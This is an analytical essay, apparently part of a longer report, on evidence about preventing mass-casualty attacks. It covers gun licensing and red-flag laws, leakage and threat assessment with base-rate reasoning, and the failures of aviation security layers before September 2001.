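Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing the number of attacks under different laws. Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University studied 604 fatal mass shootings in 45 states between 1984 and 2017. They found that laws requiring gun buyers to get a licence, with an in-person application or fingerprinting, were associated with 56 per cent fewer such shootings, according to Insurance Journal's *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws Linked To Fewer Fatal Mass Shootings* (2020). They found no such association for background checks without a licence.

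Dealers in every state have had to run the federal check since the 1990s, so every state had one for most of the study period. The state laws in question mainly extend checks to private sales. The second result therefore suggests that extending checks did not measurably reduce mass shootings, but it cannot show what would happen if dealers stopped checking buyers.

A licence may work better because it requires more than a name search. The applicant often has to visit a police station, where fingerprints make it harder to use somebody else's identity, and officials have time to look at local records. Some applicants may decide not to bother. Palo Alto University's *Don't Shoot* describes a 2020 study of mass public shootings that argues permits deter attackers by making guns harder to get. In that study, a permit law was associated with 60 per cent lower odds of a mass public shooting, with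 a 95 per cent interval from 32 to 76 per cent. A 2021 policy brief by the same researchers for the Rockefeller Institute of Government calls permits promising but reports no causal link between most of the other laws it examined and the rate of these attacks.

The two studies' similar results are less persuasive than they look because both rely on much the same states. Only a minority of states require a licence, and those states differ from the rest in other ways, including how many households own guns. The events are also rare. Webster counted 604 shootings in 45 states over 34 years, or about two per state every five years, and his count is broader than The Violence Project's. A few more or fewer attacks could change the estimate considerably. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* says more generally that evidence for most individual gun laws remains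 weak or inconsistent, because their separate effects are hard to isolate.

RAND's own review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, takes these difficulties into account. Its fifth and last scheduled edition, announced in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies of 18 types of law and rates the evidence as supportive, moderate, limited or inconclusive. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the review finds limited evidence that permit requirements and bans on high-capacity magazines may make mass shootings rarer or less deadly. For many other laws, the evidence about mass shootings is inconclusive. The rating for permits is fairly new. Earlier editions found the evidence inconclusive or had no studies that met RAND's standards (The Trace, 2024).

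### Ordinary homicide and suicide

The evidence is stronger for ordinary gun deaths. Napoletano reports that RAND finds moderate evidence that dealer checks reduce firearm homicides and that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. RAND has also become more confident that permit laws may reduce homicides, though it still rates that evidence as limited.

Research on ordinary gun deaths has found smaller effects or none. In a set of slides, Webster (2022) cites research that found no reduction in firearm homicides or suicides after Maryland and Pennsylvania adopted comprehensive checks without licensing. He also cites a study that linked licensing to an 11 per cent lower rate of firearm homicide in urban counties. If both this figure and the 56 per cent for mass shootings are right, licensing reduces mass shootings by about five times as much, in percentage terms, as it reduces urban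 firearm homicides. That would be surprising if mass shooters are more determined than other killers. Some of the larger effect may be due to chance or to other differences between the states.

Delaying a gun purchase seems to do more to prevent suicide than checking the buyer's record. RAND's review finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides, probably because a suicidal crisis can pass before the buyer collects the gun. The review's strongest evidence is that safe-storage laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among children and adolescents. Those laws are also relevant to school shooters who took guns from their families.

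The evidence is weaker for mass shootings partly because they are rare. Guns kill more than 40,000 Americans a year, so researchers can detect a fall of a few per cent, but they could not detect the same fall in a handful of massacres a year. The attackers may also respond differently to background checks. Someone who wants a gun because of a quarrel may calm down before he could find another seller, while someone who has planned an attack for months can spend a few more weeks looking for a gun. Studies comparing states cannot separate these explanations, because both predict weaker evidence for mass shootings.

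### Court orders based on current danger

Some states have a procedure for keeping guns from a person who is dangerous now but has no disqualifying record. *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) defines an extreme risk protection order as a civil court order that temporarily bars someone at imminent risk of harming themselves or others from buying or possessing guns. Twenty-one states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands allow these orders, under what are often called "red flag" laws.

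The police, or in many states a relative, ask a judge for an order and describe the recent behaviour that worries them. The judge can grant a short temporary order before the person can reply. The person can contest the evidence at a later hearing, where the judge decides whether to make a longer order, which in most states lasts up to a year.

Zeoli, Frattaroli and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme risk protection orders in response to threats of multiple victim/mass shooting*, examined 6,787 cases from California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Maryland and Washington. In 662 of them, or 10 per cent, the petition responded to a threat to kill at least three people. Judges granted 93 per cent of these petitions at the temporary stage and 84 per cent of those that reached a final hearing. According to the University of Michigan's *Extreme risk protection orders assist in preventing mass shooting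 events, study shows*, 20 per cent of the threats targeted schools, 20 per cent businesses, and 15 per cent partners and their families.

The study had no comparison group of people who made similar threats and kept their guns, and its researchers say they cannot know how many of the 662 would have attacked. The campaign group Giffords nevertheless cites the study to claim that the laws "prevented more than 650 potential multiple victim/mass shooting incidents". If all 662 people had carried out a mass shooting, six states would have had about four times as many in a few years as The Violence Project counted in the whole country in 54 years. The definitions differ, since the study includes threats against families and requires only three intended deaths, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Most of these threats would probably not have been carried out.

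The university quotes Zeoli's reply that preventing even a small percentage would save lives. If one in a hundred threats was a real plan that would have succeeded, the orders prevented six or seven attacks. That is a reasonable case for the laws, but the percentage is a guess. When the study appeared, Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that RAND had found no qualifying research on whether these orders affect mass shootings. RAND's 2026 edition finds limited evidence that they reduce suicides.

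A mistaken order does harm because it takes away a legal right based on a prediction, and a judge may at first issue it without hearing from the owner. But the order expires, and the owner can get the guns back. A court can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need to imprison someone, which makes these orders more practical against rare attackers, despite the false positives.

### What a search of past records can find

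A records search can find only what courts, police forces and hospitals have already decided about someone and reported. A buyer with little or no record passes, as 98 per cent of applicants do, and better databases would not change that. A ban on buyers with any criminal record would have applied to up to 64.5 per cent of the shooters in The Violence Project's data, but it would also have refused millions of people who would never attack anyone. At least a third of the shooters would still have passed.

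The search also covers a person's record only up to the day of the sale. More than 80 per cent of the mass shooters in the database were in crisis before they attacked, but a crisis that begins after the purchase cannot affect the check. A protection order can apply to such a person after he has bought his guns, even if he has no record, but only if someone who has noticed the danger is willing to go to court.

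## Minor offences and disclosed plans as warning signs

Before many mass shootings, somebody could have reported the danger because the attacker had frightened a partner, threatened colleagues or told a friend what he meant to do. Researchers hoping to catch attackers while they prepare have looked closely at two of these signs, a history of lesser offences and disclosure of the plan.

Threat assessment is the method that police, schools and employers use to judge whether a person is moving towards violence against a particular target. Its term for disclosure is leakage, which Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, define as communicating an intent to harm a target to a third party, such as a friend, a stranger or the readers of a blog. They count only what somebody could have discovered before the attack. A threat made directly to the target is a separate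 and less common warning sign. Two studies of attacks on public figures in the United States and western Europe found no attacker who had directly threatened the target beforehand.

### How often attackers tell somebody

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, looked for leakage among 170 of the shooters in The Violence Project's database. Silver, Horgan and Gill (2017), in *Foreshadowing targeted violence*, did the same for public mass murderers, with a looser definition that includes unintentional hints. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers "active shooters", meaning people who were killing or trying to kill others in a public place. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied lone terrorists, including some whom police caught before they could attack.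 The US Secret Service's *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) covers only school plots that failed because somebody intervened. Campus Safety's *7 Times ‘See Something, Say Something’ Stopped Potential Tragedies in 2021* (2022) reports its main results.

| Study | People studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | Told a third party of an intent to do harm | 46% |
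| Silver and colleagues, 2017 | 115 public mass murderers, 1990–2014 | Revealed thoughts or feelings that suggested coming violence | 58% |
| Silver and colleagues for the FBI, 2018 | 63 US active shooters, 2000–2013 | Revealed an intent to commit violence, including by hints and boasts | 56% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014 | 119 lone terrorists | Family or friends knew of the specific intent | 64% |
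| US Secret Service, 2021 | Students behind 67 averted school plots | Shared the plan with somebody | 94% |

These shares are not directly comparable. Peterson and colleagues relied on public sources and could not count disclosures that never became public, so their figure is probably too low. The FBI had police files, but only 63 of the 160 cases had enough detail to use, and those attacks had killed more people on average than the others.

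A listener would also have found many of the disclosures hard to interpret. Of the 79 shooters who leaked their intentions in the study by Peterson and colleagues, 44 spoke only of violence in general. The other 35 threatened a shooting, so about one in five of all the shooters studied gave anybody a specific warning. Young attackers told somebody much more often. Twelve of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools had done so, as had 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under, compared with 41 per cent of older ones.

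Investigators usually learn of a plot because somebody talked, so most plotters on a list of averted plots will have talked. The Secret Service's 94 per cent is therefore weaker evidence that tips work than it looks, even beside the 77 per cent it found among students who went through with an attack. A list of completed attacks understates how often plotters talk because, as with background checks, it omits those whom somebody stopped. Suppose 80 of 100 plotters tell a friend and the friends' reports stop 40 of them. All 40 who were stopped had talked, but only 40 of the 60 who attacked had, or 67 per cent, although the share among all plotters was 80 per cent.

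### What the listeners did

Shooters mostly confided in people they saw every day. Among the 79 in Peterson and colleagues' study, 15 told a co-worker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, eight a friend or neighbour, seven a classmate and six a member of their immediate family. Five told a bartender or waitress. Only three told a mental health professional, and two told the police. Two thirds of the disclosures were made face to face, so software on a social network could not have detected them.

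In the FBI's cases, at least one person had noticed something worrying about each attacker. The most common response was to raise it with the attacker, which happened in 83 per cent of cases. In 54 per cent, somebody who noticed did nothing, and in 41 per cent, somebody reported worrying behaviour to the police. But no bystander told the police about leakage in any of the 35 cases where it occurred.

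Meloy and O'Toole describe how listeners explain a remark away, for example by deciding it was a joke. A listener who knows others heard it too may leave them to act. Weeks before Sirhan Sirhan killed Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, he told a refuse collector that he would do it, and the man did nothing. AI developers can now be in the listener's position, as OpenAI was with an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada.

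Reporting does not always prevent an attack. In September 2008 Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari, a student at a catering college in Kauhajoki, about videos he had posted of himself firing a pistol. He had a licence for the gun and had broken no law, so the officers let him keep it. The next day he killed ten people at the college. Two years earlier he had shown a friend a clip about school shootings and said he wanted to do something similar. After another Finnish school shooting he told his half-sister that perhaps he should do the same, and she thought he was joking. Had the police known about these remarks, they might have taken the videos much more seriously.

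Researchers disagree about why attackers reveal their plans, which affects how listeners should respond. Peterson and colleagues think this leakage is often a cry for help. Shooters who had previously received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 25, and those who had been suicidal also had higher odds. They found no clear link with a desire for fame. *Errors in Table* (2022), a correction to their paper, replaces a misprinted odds ratio of 11.9 for fame-seeking with 0.3. Meloy and O'Toole think that attackers generally do not want anyone to stop them and talk out of excitement, anxiety or a wish for attention. The counselling result does not settle the disagreement, because people in counselling have an extra listener and leave more records for researchers to find.

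### Attackers who stay silent

Some of the most careful attackers told nobody about their plans in time for anyone to stop them. In 1927 Andrew Kehoe, a handyman at a school in Bath, Michigan, spent months hiding explosives under the building, and the explosions killed 45 people. He had bought the explosives in small amounts from different shops. Neighbours who heard blasts on his farm accepted his explanation that he was experimenting with dynamite, and there is no evidence that he ever mentioned his plan.

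The gunman who killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had posted his hatred of Jews online for months. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the only post that disclosed his intent to attack appeared about a minute before he did so. The man who killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland the same year had attacked its staff in hundreds of tweets. He stopped posting in January 2016 and planned the shooting for two and a half years, while his targets assumed he had moved on.

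In the mass shooting data, shooters who disclosed their plans killed 8.5 people on average and those who did not killed 6.1, so the data do not show that the deadliest attackers keep quiet. Part of this gap may come from press coverage, since journalists investigate the worst shootings most thoroughly and so find more of the warnings. The data are also weak evidence about people who make weapons that take months to build, since they are probably more careful than most gunmen.

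### Lesser crimes before a larger one

A criminal record is a weaker sign than The Violence Project's figure of nearly two thirds suggests. In the FBI's sample, only 35 per cent of the adults had a conviction, and few of those convictions were for violence. The FBI found much more misconduct that had not led to a conviction. Of the 63 attackers, 62 per cent had a history of bullying, harassing or otherwise abusive behaviour, and 16 per cent had been violent to a partner. The FBI advises investigators not to rely on whether a person has a criminal record.

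Some groups work up to a massacre through other crimes. The clearest case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara. In February 1989 members killed a follower who wanted to leave. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. In the early 1990s the sect tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the sect. Seven people died soon afterwards and an eighth in 2008. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, which killed 13 people by the usual count and injured thousands.

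Police had leads throughout. Sakamoto's flat contained an Aum badge, but there were no bodies, and the local force treated the family as missing. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators focused on a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, because he kept chemicals at home, although he had raised the alarm and his wife was in a coma from the gas. That July, people living near the sect's compound in another prefecture complained of fumes. A police laboratory later found chemical traces of sarin in soil from the area, and a newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. The sect then hurried to destroy the evidence.

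Each of Japan's prefectures had its own police force, so different forces investigated the murders, the gas attack and the fumes. Officers were also wary of appearing to persecute a registered religion, and Aum readily sued its critics. Japan did not outlaw the production of sarin until April 1995. The Tokyo police had no case of their own until February 1995, when Aum members abducted a man in the capital. The police planned to raid the sect on 22 March, but Aum expected the raids and attacked the subway two days earlier, apparently to disrupt the investigation.

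The Aum case supports the idea that ordinary policing can prevent a catastrophe. If detectives had solved the Sakamoto murders, they could have arrested Asahara years before the sect made sarin, without having to predict what he would do. But Aum's earlier crimes were grave, and the case does not show that a unit looking for card fraud or vandalism would have found the sect. A lone attacker may commit no earlier crime at all.

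### Why a common sign can be weak evidence

Finding people who might attack is a harder task for police because attackers are so rare. Suppose a population of 100 million includes 100 future attackers, and a test catches half of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. The test flags 50 attackers and about a million harmless people, so about one flag in 20,000 is correct.

The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

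odds after the sign = odds before × (share of attackers who show it ÷ share of harmless people who show it)

In this example the fraction is 50 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 50. The sign makes a person about 50 times more likely to be an attacker. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it only raises the odds from one in a million to one in 20,000. Flagging every attacker would just double those odds, to one in 10,000. Cutting wrong flags from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would instead raise them tenfold, from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000.

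Studies of leakage count the attackers who disclosed their plans, but not the harmless people who talk about killing somebody. Meloy and O'Toole point out that research on leakage had no comparison groups, and call for studies of people who made similar remarks and never attacked. The FBI warns that its findings are not a checklist and cannot predict who will become violent.

In 1966, a student named Charles Whitman told a psychiatrist at the University of Texas that he had fantasised about shooting people from the campus tower. Four months later he did so and killed 14 people. The psychiatrist defended his decision not to act by saying that other students often made similar remarks. If that was true, the remark alone was weak evidence that Whitman would attack, although he had also admitted to beating his wife.

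A criminal record is an even weaker warning sign by this rule. By a common estimate, about a third of American adults have an arrest or conviction on file. If two thirds of mass shooters do, a record is only about twice as common among them as among adults generally, and having one raises a person's chance of being a mass shooter from one in a million to one in 500,000.

### How threat assessment narrows the pool

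Threat assessors look for several signs in the same person. Meloy and O'Toole list eight, including planning or preparation, a growing fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, a first act of violence, and signs of desperation. A team usually starts with a tip. It then asks people who know the person in different settings what they have seen, since a relative may know about a new gun while a classmate has heard the threat. It also checks whether the person has the means to attack and has chosen a target or a date.

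The same illustrative population shows how this helps. Suppose 80 per cent of the attackers identified by tips have a weapon or are trying to get one, compared with 10 per cent of the harmless people. Among the people who meet that condition, 75 per cent of the attackers have chosen a target or rehearsed, compared with 0.1 per cent of the harmless people.

| After checking for | Attackers left | Harmless people left | Share who are attackers |
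|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| A tip about a disturbing remark | 50 | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Means to attack | 40 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Signs of planning | 30 | 100 | about 1 in 4 |

A one-in-four chance would give the police good reason to watch a person closely. But by then the checks would have ruled out 70 of the 100 attackers. At an hour per person, the first check alone would take a million hours, a year's work for more than 500 investigators. Real signs would probably do worse, because they overlap. A man who makes violent jokes at work may also be more likely than his colleagues to own a gun. If so, finding the gun is weaker evidence than it is in the table.

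Planning is the most useful sign because harmless people seldom show it, but it is hard to see. In the FBI's cases, many attackers already knew the site and did not need to scout it, and 35 per cent used a gun they already owned. Of the attackers whose planning time the FBI could establish, 77 per cent had planned for a week or more. This gives a team some time, though perhaps not much if nobody calls until the last few days.

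### Whether it prevents attacks, and what mistakes cost

The 67 averted school plots are the most direct evidence that acting on a warning can stop an attack. Some of the students had weapons and detailed plans, but nobody can say how many of the plots would have led to attacks. The cases also do not show whether a formal team does better than a teacher who calls the police. Tips from relatives and acquaintances have stopped terrorist plots as well.

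A trial could in principle answer the question about teams. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia randomly assigned 40 schools to use threat-assessment guidelines or continue their usual discipline. Among 201 students who had made threats, those in schools with the guidelines were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial could not show an effect on shootings because they are so rare. The Violence Project's data contain 13 mass shooters at primary and secondary schools in 54 years, and the United States has over 100,000 schools, so the average school would have such an attack less than once in 400,000 years. A one-year trial in 40 schools had about a one in 10,000 chance of including one.

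The trial does show that a team can deal with a threat and still treat most students mildly, which matters because most of the people it assesses will be harmless. Without such care, a mistake can do severe harm. In 2013 a Texas teenager spent months in jail over a Facebook comment about shooting up a kindergarten, which he said was sarcastic. A school may also expel a pupil, or an employer dismiss a worker, over a remark that the person would never have acted on.

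Responding harshly to a false alarm also makes later warnings less likely. The FBI's researchers found that friends and relatives hold back partly because they fear wrongly labelling someone they love as a killer. Peterson and colleagues say that people who want help may stop talking if the response is punishment. They recommend treating leakage more like a suicide warning, with anonymous ways to report it and affordable care for the person who disclosed the plan. Like a protection order, this response could be based on weaker evidence than an arrest requires.

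## Aviation security before September 2001

Police have to find a future gunman among millions of people, but a hijacker has to come to an airport, where staff check every passenger. On the morning of 11 September 2001, 19 members of the militant network al-Qaeda passed through these checks and boarded four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, near Washington, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

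The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the security rules, and the airlines carried them out, mostly through contractors. The FAA relied on several layers of defence, so that if one missed an attacker, another would stop him. If four layers each missed half of all attackers, independently of each other, only one attacker in 16 would get past all four. That would be about one of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, but all 19 got through. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, found serious flaws in every layer that applied to hijacking. Several layers also shared a weakness, because officials had not prepared them for a hijacker who meant to die.

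### Bombs, and hijackers who wanted to live

Officials had planned for some attacks that would kill hundreds of people. Bombs destroyed Air India flight 182 in 1985, killing 329 people, and Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, killing 270. In 1995 police in Manila uncovered the Bojinka plot to blow up 12 American airliners over the Pacific. A presidential commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore then focused on explosives, and its 1997 report did not discuss suicide hijackings.

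Hijackings were much more common than bombings. The Commission staff's *Staff Report* (2004) cites figures in which hijackings made up 87 per cent of attacks on civil aviation between 1972 and 1996. It counts 64 hijackings and three acts of sabotage worldwide from 1996 to 2000. The FAA still ranked bombs as the greater danger, because they killed more people and because it thought its defences against hijackers were better. Officials had built most of the system in response to particular attacks, some common and some rare, so it was not tuned only to common threats. It was weakest against a kind of attack that had not yet happened.

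By 2001, government testers had been reporting for twenty years that airport screeners often missed weapons. But nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for more than a decade, and many officials took this as proof that the checkpoints worked. One airline's security director described the attitude as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The tests were better evidence, because a clean record shows little when few people attempt an attack. If nobody attempts a hijacking for ten years, a checkpoint that would miss every weapon has the same record as one that would find them all.

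### Intelligence, warnings and the no-fly list

Intelligence was supposed to expose a plot before the plotters reached the airport. The FAA's 40-person intelligence unit received almost 200 pieces of threat information a day, but little of it concerned terrorists inside the United States. Barriers between intelligence and criminal investigators also hindered them from sharing information within the country.

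The FAA used intelligence to compile a no-fly list of people known to pose a direct threat to aircraft. On 11 September it contained 12 names. The State Department's list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000, including two of the hijackers. The FAA had access to some of that list but apparently found it too difficult to use. Like a gun shop's background check, a perfect name search would have caught only people already identified, which meant two of the 19 hijackers, though stopping those two might have exposed the rest.

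The FAA's security office had considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking in the United States since at least March 1998. It discussed in its 1998 and 1999 intelligence reports whether al-Qaeda might crash an airliner into an American landmark, and judged this unlikely. In early 2001 the FAA mentioned suicide hijacking in a presentation to airlines and airports, but added that "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". In briefings that spring, it noted that hijackers seeking "a spectacular explosion" rather than an exchange of prisoners would probably prefer a domestic flight.

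Between 1 April and 10 September, 52 of the unit's 105 daily summaries mentioned al-Qaeda or its leader, Usama Bin Ladin. Five reported that al-Qaeda was training to hijack aircraft or could do so, and two mentioned suicide operations, though not against aviation. The FAA also knew that immigration officers had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in August after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school. It learned only after the attacks that an FBI agent in Phoenix had urged a closer look at flight schools in a July memo.

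These warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. The unit had opened more than 1,200 case files on threats since 1993, and the FAA could not have tightened security for each one. The Commission's staff found no evidence that the FAA had specific intelligence of a plan to use airliners as weapons. But FAA leaders wanted either an incident or "specific and credible" evidence before they acted, and their own intelligence officials said such evidence is rare in counterterrorism. That summer the agency advised airlines to be alert but did not significantly tighten its checkpoint rules. The senior operations executives at both airlines whose aircraft were hijacked did not know the threat had risen.

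A bank can wait for the first cases of a new fraud before responding, but taking the same approach to suicide hijackings meant accepting at least one successful attack.

### Selecting ten hijackers and checking their bags

The next layer was the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which compared each passenger's details with a risk profile and also chose some passengers at random. The FAA used it mainly against bombers who might check in a suitcase and then leave the airport. Airlines therefore had to scan a selected passenger's checked bags for explosives or keep them off the aircraft until he had boarded. Neither step could stop a hijacker who had no bomb and intended to board. Prescreening focused on potential bombers, not potential hijackers (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

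Official documents give different counts of the hijackers the airlines selected. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*, a staff paper from January 2004, lists nine, and the Commission's chairmen, Kean and Hamilton, repeat that number in *Without Precedent*. The Commission's *Notes* to its final report give ten. The tenth is Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers. The staff paper omits him because it covers only selections for the four hijacked flights, and the computer selected him in Portland, Maine, where he caught a connecting flight to Boston.

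The CAPPS computer system made eight of the ten selections, although the notes attribute all ten to it. A check-in agent at Dulles airport, near Washington, chose the other two men because one lacked photo identification and the agent found both suspicious. CAPPS seems to have picked Atta at random, so its risk profile identified at most seven of the 19 hijackers.

| Flight | Hijackers | Chosen by computer | Chosen by agent | Effect of selection |
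|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Bags scanned (2 men), held until he boarded (Atta), none checked (1) |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | 0 | None |
| American 77 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Bags held until they boarded (2), none checked (3) |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Bag scanned (1) |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 2 | |

Four of the ten selected hijackers had no checked bags, so selection had no effect on them. The 9/11 Commission's final report says that only passengers with checked bags could be selected, which is hard to reconcile with those four cases. Probably, anyone could be selected, but selection affected only passengers with checked bags.

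Prescreening flagged more than half of the September 11 hijackers but stopped none of them. Until the late 1990s, the FAA had required airlines to search the hand luggage of flagged passengers. It dropped this requirement when it computerised prescreening, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays.

About 1.8 million people flew each day. If CAPPS had selected 5 per cent of them (an illustrative figure), it would have flagged about 90,000 harmless passengers that day along with the ten hijackers, or 9,000 for every hijacker. No airline could refuse to carry that many people. But searching their hand luggage at five minutes each would have taken 7,500 hours, an average of about 13 hours at each of the country's 563 commercial airports. That would have been tolerable, because a mistaken search delays an innocent traveller by only a few minutes.

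It is less clear that the searches would have worked. In *The Four Flights*, 9/11 Commission staff thought that fuller screening of selected passengers would have had a better chance of finding the Mace or pepper spray that hijackers apparently used on at least two aircraft. But screeners would have returned any short knives, and none of the hijackers on United 175 had been selected.

### Checkpoints and short knives

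The FAA designed the checkpoints to find guns, large knives and bombs. Airlines set the metal detectors to detect objects with at least as much metal as a small handgun. The rules prohibited blades of four inches or longer, and the airlines' FAA-approved guide allowed shorter pocket knives. The guide banned box cutters but did not explain how to tell one from a permitted utility knife.

In 1993, officials considered banning all knives but rejected the idea because detectors sensitive enough to find small blades would have caused many more false alarms and longer queues. They also did not regard short knives as menacing. This was a defensible compromise against a hijacker who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, but a short knife is much more dangerous if the crew has instructions to cooperate and the hijacker can fly the aircraft himself.

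The hijacked flights left from three airports, and only Dulles filmed its checkpoints. Three of the five hijackers who passed through there set off the first metal detector, and two of them also set off the second. A screener checked those two with a hand-held detector and let them through without finding out what had caused the alarm. An expert who watched the video called the screener's work "marginal at best". A better screener might still have made no difference, because the hijackers had bought several short knives and the rules would have required the screener to return any he found.

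The Commission's staff concluded that the hijackers had practised a method meant to work anywhere, however good the screeners. Test results from Newark airport fit this view. Its screeners had matched or beaten the national average in the two years before the attacks, but United 93's four hijackers got past them too. Catching more guns would not have helped, because the hijackers did not bring any.

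### Instructions to cooperate, and cockpit doors

Once on board, the hijackers faced crews trained in the Common Strategy, the approved response to a hijacking. Crews were taught not to try to overpower hijackers, but to delay, accommodate their demands if necessary, land as soon as possible and discourage passengers from heroics. Officials had developed this approach from decades of hijackings, which suggested that the longer one lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. It was good advice for dealing with people who had demands, but it relied on the assumption, in the words of one FAA official, that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

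The Common Strategy was based on experience of repeated hijackings, much as an abuse team's defences are based on repeated cases of misuse. The al-Qaeda hijackers took advantage of this. They claimed to have bombs, herded passengers to the back and, on at least two flights, announced or tried to announce that they were returning to the airport. This looked like an ordinary hijacking, so crews had no reason to depart from their training.

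Since the 1960s, rules had required crews to keep the cockpit door locked in flight, but crews did not always comply. The door also had to open easily in an emergency, and an intruder could force it. One key fitted every Boeing 757 and 767, the types the hijackers took. Each American Airlines flight attendant carried one, and United kept them in the cabin. Nobody knows how the hijackers got in. A stronger door might not have kept them out while crews were expected to cooperate with hijackers. Early in 2001, a pilots' union official said that even if the door were a vault, he would open it if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

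Armed air marshals might have fought back, but the FAA had only 33 and used them on international flights.

### The passengers of United 93

The people who adapted fastest had no official role in security. *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, reconstructs the hijacking of United 93. The flight left Newark at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late, and four hijackers attacked at 9:28, after two other aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. At least ten passengers and two crew members telephoned people on the ground, and several learned about the crashes during these calls. By one account they voted on whether to fight back.

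The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 began fighting back at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking started. The hijacker at the controls rolled and pitched the aircraft to throw them off their feet, but they kept attacking the cockpit. At 10:03, when the passengers were apparently seconds from breaking in, the hijackers crashed the aircraft about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where their target was the Capitol or the White House. All 33 passengers and seven crew members died, but nobody on the ground was killed.

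Official warnings were slower. At 9:07, air traffic controllers in Boston asked the FAA's command centre to tell aircraft in flight to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the centre did so. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, started sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at 9:24. The captain asked him to confirm it at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later.

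The passengers on United 93 were able to adapt because al-Qaeda used the same method several times in one morning and their flight had taken off late. On United 175, one passenger guessed that the hijackers meant to fly into a building, and another said that people were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the aircraft crashed only about 20 minutes after the hijacking began. On American 11, the first aircraft taken, nobody had an earlier attack to learn from. United 93 is therefore good evidence that people can adapt very quickly, but its passengers did so only after other attacks had killed many people.

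Ordinary border control may also have helped the passengers on United 93, which had four hijackers where the other flights had five. The missing man was probably Mohamed al Kahtani, whom a suspicious immigration inspector had turned away at Orlando airport in August. In the winter of 1999–2000, a customs inspector's questions had led to the arrest of another al-Qaeda member, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. Nobody had asked immigration inspectors to look for terrorists. Both cases support the view that routine checks can catch people planning a mass-casualty attack, although the 19 hijackers still got into the country.

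### Locked doors and the last plot

Airlines and regulators changed the official defences over the following months. The FAA required reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003, and new instructions told pilots to keep the door shut and land, whatever happened in the cabin. The two changes depend on each other, since a strong door is little use if the pilot will open it. Passengers had changed their behaviour without instructions. In December 2001 and again in December 2009, passengers and crew overpowered men who were trying to set off bombs on flights to the United States.

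Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over screening from the airlines. Critics soon doubted that screening had improved much. Salon (2004) quoted the aviation consultant Michael Boyd, who compared security before and after the attacks and said that "the flaws are still there".

In 2008 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated which of the new measures were worth the money. They assumed that without the measures, an attack on the scale of September 2001 would happen once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They estimated that reinforced cockpit doors removed about a sixth of this risk, saving 50 lives a year for $40 million, or $800,000 per life. Air marshals, who were on only a small share of flights, removed an estimated sixtieth, saving five lives a year for $900 million, or $180 million per life. American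 regulators usually consider a safety measure reasonable if it costs between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

Mueller and Stewart's estimates of risk reduction are judgements, not measurements, and nobody knows how often such attacks would happen. Their comparison holds even with large errors in these figures. If attacks came once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, still within the usual range. To bring the cost of marshals down to $10 million per life saved, they would need to be 18 times as effective as estimated, or such attacks would need to happen nearly twice a year. Marshals may also deter other attacks, but defenders of the programme would have to show that this effect is very large.

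Other critics say that screening keeps changing to stop the previous plot. Screeners started checking shoes after a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes in 2001, and restricted liquids after British police uncovered a liquid-explosives plot in 2006. The TSA greatly expanded its use of body scanners after a bomber hid explosives in his underwear in 2009. Schneier argues that attackers move on to another method, and that only reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back have made flying much safer since 2001.

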